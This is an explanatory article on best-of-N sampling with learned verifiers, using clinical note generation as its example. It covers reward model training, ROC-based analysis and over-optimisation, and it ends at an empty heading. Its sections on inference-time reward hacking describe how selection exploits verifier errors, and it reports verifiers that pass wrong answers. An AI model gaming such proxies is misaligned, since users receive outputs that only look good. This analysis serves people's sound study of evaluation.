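# Best-of-N sampling with learned verifiers, and why finding errors does not predict what physicians prefer

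## What is best-of-N sampling, and what does the verifier do?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without changing the model. A language model chooses each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs, called candidates, for one prompt, scores each of them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores come from a second model, the verifier, which is trained to score good outputs above bad ones.

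Best-of-N sampling is only as good as the verifier's scores, which estimate each output's true quality. For a medical note, the standard for true quality is physicians' judgement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) distinguishes the learned reward function, which the user can compute, from the ground-truth reward function, which the user cares about but doesn't know.

### One visit, many draft notes

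Take a patient who sees a doctor about neck pain after a car accident. Software records the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into the note that goes into the patient's record. The trade name for this is ambient scribing. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, built a verifier for such notes at the Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois. They worked on the "Assessment and Plan", the part of the note that lists the patient's problems and what the doctor means to do about each. With best-of-N sampling, the work goes like this:

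1. The language model receives the transcript and writes a draft.
2. It does the same again from the same transcript, N times in all. In one experiment Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 drafts per visit.
3. The verifier processes the transcript together with one draft at a time, and each draft ends up with a single number.
4. The software keeps the draft with the highest number and discards the rest.

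Given a transcript x and draft notes y₁ to y_N, best-of-N sampling selects the note yᵢ with the highest verifier score, r(x, yᵢ).

The verifier doesn't edit or merge drafts, so the final note can't be better than the best draft. The method is practical only because running the verifier takes little time and money. A physician who spent one minute on each draft would need 33 hours to get through 2,000 drafts for a single visit. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several verifiers, says imperfect verifiers are generally worth using because they save the time and money that expert labels require.

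### How a verifier learns to score

The verifier is a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a text into a score. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses the score to update the model that generates the text. Best-of-N sampling leaves that model unchanged and uses the score only to choose among its finished outputs.

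Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They published about 65,000 such comparisons and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They used the model mainly for reinforcement learning, but also ran best-of-N sampling with up to 2,048 candidates as a simple way to see what happens when selection strongly favors a high score.

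The usual formula for learning from pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out. It ties the scores of two outputs, rᵢ and rⱼ, to the probability that a person prefers output i:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.05 if the preferred output leads by three points and 3.05 if it trails by three. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing,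 and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. Relative scores are enough for best-of-N sampling because it needs only the order of the outputs.

A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier without pairs in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by checking its final answer. The verifier learned to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, they drew 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest score. With enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the language model 30 times bigger. A known flaw in the labels is that solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning still count as correct.

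The labels matter more here than the formula. Lambert points out that Bradley-Terry training can also use a correct answer as the preferred member of each pair and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. The resulting model has the form of a preference model, but it learns correctness. A preference label records that someone liked one output more than another, and both may be free of errors. A correctness label puts all error-free outputs in one class, so it can't show which of two error-free notes a physician would prefer. This hardly matters for a sum with one right answer, but it might matter a great deal for a clinical note.

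### One score or many

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole output. The term is used somewhat loosely, since it also covers the 2021 mathematics verifier, which predicted after every token whether the final answer would be correct. A process reward model scores each step, and its designers have to decide how to combine the step scores into one number for the ranking.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared process and outcome reward models on harder mathematics. People labelled 800,000 individual steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the process reward model learned to predict these labels. A solution's score was the product of its step probabilities, which estimates the probability that every step is right. When the process reward model chose among up to 1,860 candidates per problem, its choices were correct on 78.2% of a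 500-problem test set. It beat the outcome reward model at every N, and its lead grew with N. The two models were trained on different data, which may have affected the comparison, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

Lambert also lists the mean and the minimum as alternatives to multiplying the step scores, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one note has step scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and another has 0.60 three times. The first note has the higher mean, 0.67 to 0.60, but the second has the higher product, 0.22 to 0.09. Multiplying also gives longer notes lower scores. Ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60 and twenty have a product of 0.36, even though the individual steps score the same.

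Wang and colleagues also multiply the step scores, and they print two notes for the neck-pain visit with their scores. In the accurate note, which prescribes two drugs, orders an MRI scan and asks the patient back in a week, every step scores above 0.5. The other note includes a neck brace and a heat wrap that the conversation gives no basis for (0.0067), omits the MRI (0.11, on a step that represents completeness), adds a referral to a neurologist (0.03), and sets the return visit in a month (0.0067). Those four scores alone multiply to about one in seven million, so the accurate note would be selected over this one. The step scores also show which parts of a note are wrong, which a single score can't do. The same trained model can serve as an outcome reward model if one uses only the last step's score, which represents the quality of the whole note.

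### The best case, and what stands in its way

How much could best-of-N sampling help if the verifier never made a mistake? Suppose every draft is either good or bad, each is good with probability p, and the drafts are independent. All N of them are bad with probability (1−p)^N. A perfect selector therefore returns a good draft with probability

1 − (1−p)^N

| Candidates (N) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
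|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

Best-of-N sampling is appealing because a model that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries.

The table is too optimistic, even for a perfect selector, because p varies from prompt to prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a small Llama model had an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, and extra tries at those helped little.

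For a real selector, Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a good candidate exists times the probability that the verifier selects one given that it exists. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also separates generation from selection. If all 2,000 drafts for the neck-pain visit leave out the MRI, no verifier can help, and if forty of them include it, the verifier still has to score one of those forty highest.

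Drawing more candidates reliably improves only the first factor. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes two resources, coverage and identifiability. More samples make a good candidate more likely to appear, but no easier to recognise. Iyengar reports that, with enough samples, a correct solution turns up for 98% of the MATH problems, while majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer, stays near 43%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the generation-verification gap. Majority voting isn't a learned verifier, and it is little use for clinical notes. Because 2,000 drafts of free text have no final answer to count, a verifier has to choose among them.

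Best-of-N sampling is common despite these problems. In 2026, Iyengar called sampling many candidates and keeping one "a standard way" to make language models more accurate, and *FUSE* describes repeated sampling with imperfect scoring as a common part of training pipelines too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the method to agents, models that carry out long tasks in many actions. It is also used for writing, where no answer key exists. For *StoryAlign* (2026), a language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and reward models picked the best of each 16. Storytelling is one of the older uses. Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Nichols and colleagues that sampled story continuations and ranked them by what human workers had preferred.

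### One verifier, many accuracies

The usual measure of a verifier's accuracy is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two outputs higher. This accuracy depends on which outputs are compared. Stiennon and colleagues tested a single reward model, their largest main one at 6.7 billion parameters, on several sets of summaries, and they also had human accuracy figures for most of the sets.

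| What the reward model had to prefer | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| The original summary, over a copy that swaps who did what | 97.2% | no figure |
| A summary after a person's small improvement, over the version before it | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, where the improvement made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| The news summary that a labeller preferred | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The same weights produced all four numbers. The first row is close to perfect, but it does not reflect the model's bias towards longer summaries, which appears in the third. The last row looks poor, but it is only slightly below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

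The clinical verifier shows the same property more strongly. It picked the error-free note over copies with deliberate mistakes in 98.8% of cases, but picked the note a physician had preferred out of three in only 56.2%. In use, it will instead choose one note for the patient's record from a few thousand drafts of the same visit, all written by one language model. It is unclear which of the two accuracies, if either, predicts how good that note will be.

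## How does the quality of the chosen output depend on the verifier's accuracy?

The clinical verifier's two accuracy figures come from tests on small, selected sets of notes. To estimate the quality of the note that best-of-N sampling returns from such a figure, we need a model of how a verifier's mistakes affect the choice. The simplest model treats every output as either good or bad.

### A verifier that passes or fails each output

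Suppose the verifier only passes or fails each draft, and the software picks at random among the drafts that pass. Three probabilities then determine how likely the chosen draft is to be good. As before, the generator produces a good draft with probability p. The verifier accepts a good draft with probability t and a bad one with probability f, its false positive rate.

Take a generator with p = 0.1 and a verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are good and 900 are bad. The verifier accepts 95 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones, so only 95 of the 185 accepted drafts are good, or 51%. In general, a share pt of all drafts is good and accepted, and a share (1−p)f is bad and accepted, which gives

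share of accepted outputs that are good = pt / (pt + (1−p)f)

If the generator is better, with p = 0.5, the same verifier accepts 475 good drafts and 50 bad ones, so the share of accepted drafts that are good rises to 90%.

Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this share. It only makes it likelier that at least one candidate passes. Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a good output from N candidates. If s is the probability that a draft passes, pt + (1−p)f, the chance is

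(pt / s) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

where a prompt on which no candidate passes counts as a failure. The table compares this verifier with a perfect one.

| Candidates (N) | p = 0.1, perfect | p = 0.1, t = 0.95, f = 0.10 | p = 0.5, perfect | p = 0.5, t = 0.95, f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% | 75% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 99.9% | 90% |
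| 50 | 99.5% | 51% | over 99.99% | 90% |

With few candidates, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as the perfect one, and its limit shows only when there are more. With a single candidate, using it is slightly worse than using no verifier, because it rejects some good drafts and has no others to replace them. Iyengar found a larger loss with software agents that fix real bugs. When each agent had one attempt, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

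Writing the limit as odds shows which of the verifier's mistakes matter most:

odds that an accepted output is good = p/(1−p) × t/f

The generator determines the first factor and the verifier determines the second. Here t/f is 9.5, so the verifier turns odds of 1 to 9 into roughly even odds. Accepting every good draft (t = 1) would raise the limit only from 51% to 53%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 68%, and cutting it to 0.01 would raise it to 91%. The false positive rate matters more here because more sampling can make up for rejecting a good draft but not for accepting a bad one.

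Checking each draft several times and taking a majority vote helps only if it raises t/f. Iyengar tested this using eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking nine votes raised these rates to 96% and 53%, so the success rate stayed about the same. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points at 64 candidates.

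### Can a weak model retry its way to the top?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the limit on code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when GPT-4o was a leading model. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run a solution on sample inputs and check the outputs. These tests served as the verifier. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of both collections. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

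If a weak model's solutions that pass the verifier are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will close the gap. This was true of many weaker models compared with GPT-4o, despite some hope at the time that a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying until a solution passed.

Differences in difficulty between tasks make the problem worse. Stroebl and colleagues modeled the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by treating 58% of tasks as easy and 42% as hard. Llama solves an easy task on 87% of attempts and a hard one on 13%, and the unit tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, 96% of the accepted solutions to easy tasks are correct, but only 37% of those to hard tasks are. If the software stops at the first solution that passes, a solution accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. When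 the first attempt fails the tests, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so a solution accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time.

They also assigned a penalty to wrong solutions that pass the verifier. When this penalty was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined this way, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. A wrong drug dose in a patient's record could plausibly warrant a ratio higher than four.

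Iyengar's 2026 follow-up found that, across 17 models on HumanEval, the false positive rate rose with the strength of the generator. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This result and the finding about weak models can both be true because they concern different fractions. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many accepted solutions are wrong, while Iyengar measured how many wrong solutions the tests accept, which is f. A strong model's failures are presumably often near misses, which a thin set of tests doesn't catch, but they are also rare. If the weak model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90% (made-up rates), then with Iyengar's values of f and t = 1, 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

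So a verifier's false positive rate also depends on the generator, and anyone who switches to a new generator has to measure it again. Reward models are partly an exception. Iyengar used 19 of them to score wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the large model. When Iyengar reset the mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had given higher scores to the large model's answers, both correct and wrong. Such a shift doesn't affect best-of-N sampling from a single generator.

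### From a pass mark to a ranking

A verifier with graded scores is equivalent to many pass-or-fail verifiers, one for each possible pass mark. At a low mark nearly everything passes, so t and f are both close to 1. Raising the mark lowers both, but f falls faster if the verifier is useful. Plotting t against f for every possible mark gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one prompt with good and bad outputs, this curve and the generator's success rate p fully determine how well best-of-N sampling does. The chance of returning a good output is

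1 − N(1−p) ∫₀¹ [(1−p)(1−f) + p(1−t(f))]^(N−1) df

The subtracted term is the chance that a bad output wins by outscoring the other N−1 candidates. The expression in square brackets is the share of all outputs that score below a given value, and the integral averages over the scores a bad output might get.

With two candidates, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1−p)A, where A is the area under the ROC curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines this area as the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. A is therefore the verifier's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect output from the generator, and it is the only property of the verifier that affects best-of-2 quality.

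*UniScale* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.81 for a verifier on 105,840 answers. If each answer has a 50% chance of being correct (p = 0.5), best-of-2 sampling with that AUC would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%, compared with 75% for a perfect verifier. The real gain is probably a little smaller because the 0.81 pools answers to different questions. A verifier can raise its pooled AUC by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 on pooled software bug fixes and 0.75 within single tasks.

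With many candidates, a different part of the curve takes over. Dorner and colleagues showed that as N grows, the chance of success approaches

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, the end with the strictest pass marks. This is the pass-or-fail formula again, with t/f taken at the strictest mark instead of an ordinary one. If some good outputs score higher than any bad output ever does, the limit is 100%.

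Two verifiers with the same pairwise accuracy can produce very different results when there are many candidates. Suppose 10% of drafts are good. Verifier A gives the top score to 60% of good drafts and to no bad ones, while verifier B gives the bottom score to 60% of bad drafts and to no good ones. Both score the remaining drafts at random. Each has a pairwise accuracy of 80%, and with two candidates, each selects a good draft about 15% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, A's success rate approaches 100%, because there is almost always a good draft with the top score. B's never exceeds 22%, because B screens out 60% of bad drafts but can't distinguish the other 40% from good ones.

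Real verifiers also come apart like this. Dorner and colleagues had language models grade answers to school mathematics problems from 0 to 10, averaging five grades per answer, and their formula predicted the results on single questions closely. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the whole problem set, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, and a gap opened up with more. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the problem is general: results at small N can't pin down the results at large N, so a trial with four drafts is weak evidence about what will happen with 2,000. (They proved too that accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve bends steadily downward. The other case needs separate treatment.)

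Rejection sampling, which draws outputs until one clears a fixed pass mark, approaches the same limit as best-of-N sampling, though it does better for the same average number of samples when the curve has that regular shape. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis to include the generator's coverage and derives exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

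Iyengar's results show that the quality of the chosen answer depends heavily on how well the verifiers rank the top candidates. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers succeeded on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, the same highest-score rule succeeded on about 43% of problems, worse than relying on a single judge's verdict.

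### When quality comes in degrees

Since one error-free note can still be better than another, suppose instead that true quality is a number, and that across the drafts for one visit, scores and quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A draft's quality can then be split into two parts:

quality = r × score + √(1−r²) × noise

The noise has an average of zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-N sampling looks only at scores, so the noise of the chosen draft still averages zero. The score of the chosen draft is the largest of N normal draws. Its quality is therefore, on average,

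expected gain = r × (expected maximum of N normal draws)

*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits (2026)* derives a result of the same form for a different problem, choosing among options by their estimated rewards. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
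| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.26 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |

A gain of 0.53 means the chosen draft is, on average, as good as one at the 70th percentile, and a gain of 1.59 corresponds to the 94th. The two right-hand columns show that choosing from five drafts with a verifier of r = 0.9 gives a slightly larger gain than choosing from 2,000 with a verifier of r = 0.3. The maximum grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, as Yano and colleagues note, so going from 16 drafts to 2,000 doesn't quite double the gain.

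These are averages, and with a weak verifier the quality of any single choice depends heavily on chance. At N = 16, the chosen draft is still worse than an average draft about 29% of the time when r = 0.3, but less than 1% of the time when r = 0.9.

Papers on reward models rarely report r for drafts of a single text, but the same normal model lets one convert pairwise accuracy into r. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, equals (2/π) arcsin(r) for jointly normal variables, a relation that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces to a 1909 work by Greiner. Tau is also twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. Together these give

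pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Pairwise accuracy can make a verifier seem weaker than it is. At r = 0.3 the accuracy is 60%, which still improves quality by half a standard deviation when the verifier chooses from 16 drafts. At r = 0.9 the verifier is very strong, yet its pairwise accuracy is only 86%.

The conversion works only for random pairs of drafts from the generator. If the two drafts in each pair are further apart in quality, the same verifier will look more accurate. At r = 0.3, it ranks 59% of pairs correctly when they differ by one standard deviation of quality, 81% when they differ by four, and 98.7% when they differ by ten. A note that someone has damaged on purpose might be ten standard deviations from the original, although no ordinary pair of drafts is that far apart. A verifier can therefore rank such damaged pairs almost perfectly and still correlate only weakly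 with quality among real drafts.

The formula also depends heavily on the assumption of normality, especially at N = 2,000, where the relation between score and quality must hold for the most extreme scores.

### A perfect ranking and a nearly perfect one

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a verifier with perfect pairwise accuracy is optimal for best-of-N sampling. Such a verifier ranks every pair of outputs correctly, so it orders any set of candidates by true quality and gives the best one the highest score. The result does not assume normal distributions or depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

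The paper's main subject is how reinforcement learning differs from best-of-N sampling. A reward model can rank every output correctly and still make training very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model tends to produce, because the differences between those scores provide little training signal.

The proposition requires 100% accuracy on every possible set of pairs, and it gives no guarantee for a verifier that comes close. A verifier could rank 100 drafts perfectly except for putting the worst one on top. It would get 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 98%, but best-of-100 sampling would return the worst draft. Conversely, a verifier that puts the best draft first and ranks all the others backwards has a pairwise accuracy of 2%, but best-of-100 sampling returns the best draft. Razin and colleagues use a reward model much like the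 second verifier in another of their proofs. Both cases are contrived, but they show that average accuracy over pairs doesn't guarantee the quality of the top-ranked draft.

Accuracy on a selected kind of pair guarantees even less. To measure this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, the small language model they wanted to improve, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of outputs by other models. A separate, stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. They then tested each of the five reward models on both kinds of pairs.

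| Training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | Accuracy on Pythia's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All from UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| All from Pythia | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Someone who chose a verifier by its accuracy on the public collection would pick the wrong one for Pythia. Razin and colleagues didn't run best-of-N sampling with these models, but the normal model gives a rough estimate of how much smaller the gain would be. The chosen verifier's accuracy of 76.2% on the public collection corresponds to r = 0.73 and a predicted gain of 1.29 standard deviations with 16 candidates. On Pythia's own outputs, the same verifier has r = 0.27 and a predicted gain of 0.48, while the verifier that did worse on the public collection has a predicted gain of 0.85.

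## Why can more candidates make the choice worse?

In the normal model, drawing more candidates always helps, though by less and less. In practice, quality often rises with N for a while and then falls. This fall is called over-optimisation, where selecting harder on the verifier's score lowers true quality.

With a large N, the selected draft comes from the extreme top of the verifier's scores, where its rare large mistakes are concentrated. Suppose one draft in every thousand is terrible but gets a top score from the verifier. Such a draft appears in about one in 200 sets of 5 candidates, but in 86% of sets of 2,000, and it nearly always wins when it appears. The verifier's average accuracy is the same in both cases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends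 to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

Adding candidates lowers the quality of the chosen output only if bad outputs are more common among the very highest scores than among slightly lower ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that the noise in the normal model makes the chosen output less good than its score suggests but does not cause this decline.

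### The best correct candidate against the best incorrect one

Yano and colleagues worked out when this happens for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-N sampling returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores in a group of m candidates are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of them is roughly

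μ + σ√(2 log m)

where log is the natural logarithm. The mean is a fixed head start, while the second term keeps growing with m, and it grows faster if the spread σ is larger. With few candidates, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With very many, the group with the larger spread does. This gives four patterns.

| Group with the higher mean score | Group with the larger spread | Success rate as N grows |
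|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% |

When scores aren't normally distributed, adding candidates initially improves the choice only if a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Once there are many candidates, the effect of adding more depends on whether correct or incorrect candidates have more of the extremely high scores.

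Even when the success rate approaches 100%, it does so slowly. With normally distributed scores and an imperfect verifier, the failure rate shrinks only about as fast as a power of N, while a perfect selector's failure rate shrinks exponentially with N.

In the second row of the table, the incorrect candidates catch up when the two maxima are equal. Setting them equal, and ignoring the different sizes of the two groups, gives

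n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If correct answers lead by 1 on average and the spreads are 1.0 and 1.3, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259. The result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the incorrect answers have a spread of 1.2, n* is about 270,000, and if they have a spread of 1.5, it is 7.

Yano and colleagues point out that n* only approximates where the two maxima meet and is not the exact best N. n* can be far from the best N. Suppose half the candidates are correct in the example with spreads of 1.0 and 1.3. Calculating the success rate directly from the two distributions gives these figures.

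| Candidates (N) | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 53% |

The best N is about 15, so 259 candidates is well past the peak. At 2,000, the verifier does barely better than picking at random. It is safer to treat n* as a warning sign than as a target, although Yano and colleagues report good agreement between n* and the best N in their own simulations.

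This example also covers a case that Dorner and colleagues' ROC analysis left open. They proved that adding candidates never lowers accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. In this example, almost everything with an extremely high score is wrong, so the slope drops to zero at the strictest pass marks and the curve isn't concave.

### Do real scores behave like this?

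Yano and colleagues used reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems came from three mathematics collections and one programming collection. The correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, the correct answers had the higher mean and the incorrect answers had the larger variance. Under the normal model, this combination makes the choice improve at first and then worsen as candidates are added.

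Yet accuracy over all the problems kept rising. With the smallest Skywork reward model, it rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. The fall appears in a subset of problems that Yano and colleagues label as over-optimisation. On those problems, accuracy rose from 15.8% at N = 32 to a peak of 16.3% at N = 256, then dropped to 3.7% at N = 8,192. They don't explain how they picked the subset. If they picked problems on which accuracy had fallen, the selection itself accounts for part of the fall.

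The variance of incorrect answers' scores probably overstates the risk of choosing one of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these scores stretched further below their average than above it for all six reward models. Very low scores increase the variance, but an answer with a very low score never wins. The risk depends on the spread of the highest scores, which variance measures poorly when the distribution is lopsided.

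### How hard is the verifier selecting?

To compare experiments, researchers usually measure selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here says how far the distribution of kept outputs has moved from the distribution the generator produces. For best-of-N sampling the standard formula is

log N − (N−1)/N

which gives 0 for one candidate, 1.8 for 16, 3.6 for 100 and 6.6 for 2,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.7, so pressure grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

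This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. After a few draws, best-of-N sampling almost always returns the better one, so further draws change almost nothing. The true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the generator almost never repeats an output among the N candidates, which is usually safe to assume for a long free-text note but not for a one-word answer.

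Gao and colleagues used this measure to draw the first careful curves of over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and Gao and colleagues used most of those labels to train other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with these and checked the choices against the large one. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in quality followed

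gain = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that value, which is four times the divergence. If the peak is at 100 candidates, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it predicted the results well.

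Larger reward models and more training pairs both raised quality and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did barely better than chance. Selection improved a larger generator less, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence. All these curves show how one model's scores depart from another's, and a reward model that stands in for people may be easier to imitate than people are.

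Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the verifier and K is the allowed divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is that M comparisons can distinguish only a limited number of outputs, so they contain only enough information to pick the best of a limited set. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no further information to guide stronger selection, which then risks over-optimisation. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Under this rule, extra data looks like a slow remedy, because going from 30,000 to 300,000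 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 11%.

### How large can the loss be?

The curves describe what happened in particular experiments. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead proved what can happen in the worst case. They measure regret, which is how far the chosen output's expected quality falls short of what a better way of producing outputs would achieve. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and constants left out, the regret of best-of-N sampling is at most

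C log(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

Here ε² is the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the generator rarely produces the desired outputs. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to turn up, while the second term grows because of the verifier's mistakes.

The second term is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose a verifier has ε = 0.01, a typical error of one point in a hundred. It could have that error if it scored almost every draft perfectly but was off by 0.45 on one draft in 2,000. With 2,000 candidates, such a draft is likely to appear, and its error equals √(Nε²). With 16 candidates, √(Nε²) is only 0.04. An average error measured on a test set gives very little information about mistakes too rare to be likely to appear in that set.

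Huang and colleagues also showed that the bound can't be improved much, because for any ε up to a quarter, the loss in some cases grows at about this rate. Even with the best N, best-of-N sampling can lose about ε^(2/3), while the best possible selection rule loses about ε. At ε = 0.01, those losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01. These cases are built to be as bad as possible, and the gap closes if the generator produces every desirable output reasonably often and N is well chosen.

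Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that as N grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once, which gives the same four shapes that Yano and colleagues found. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose the only good outputs are those with verifier scores between the 70th and 80th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The chance of returning a good one rises to 17% at N = 4, falls to 3% at N = 25 and rises to 63% at N = 1,000. The theorem holds if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, or the reverse. That may be a reasonable assumption for many verifiers, but it has to be checked before treating the first peak as the only one.

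### Choosing less greedily

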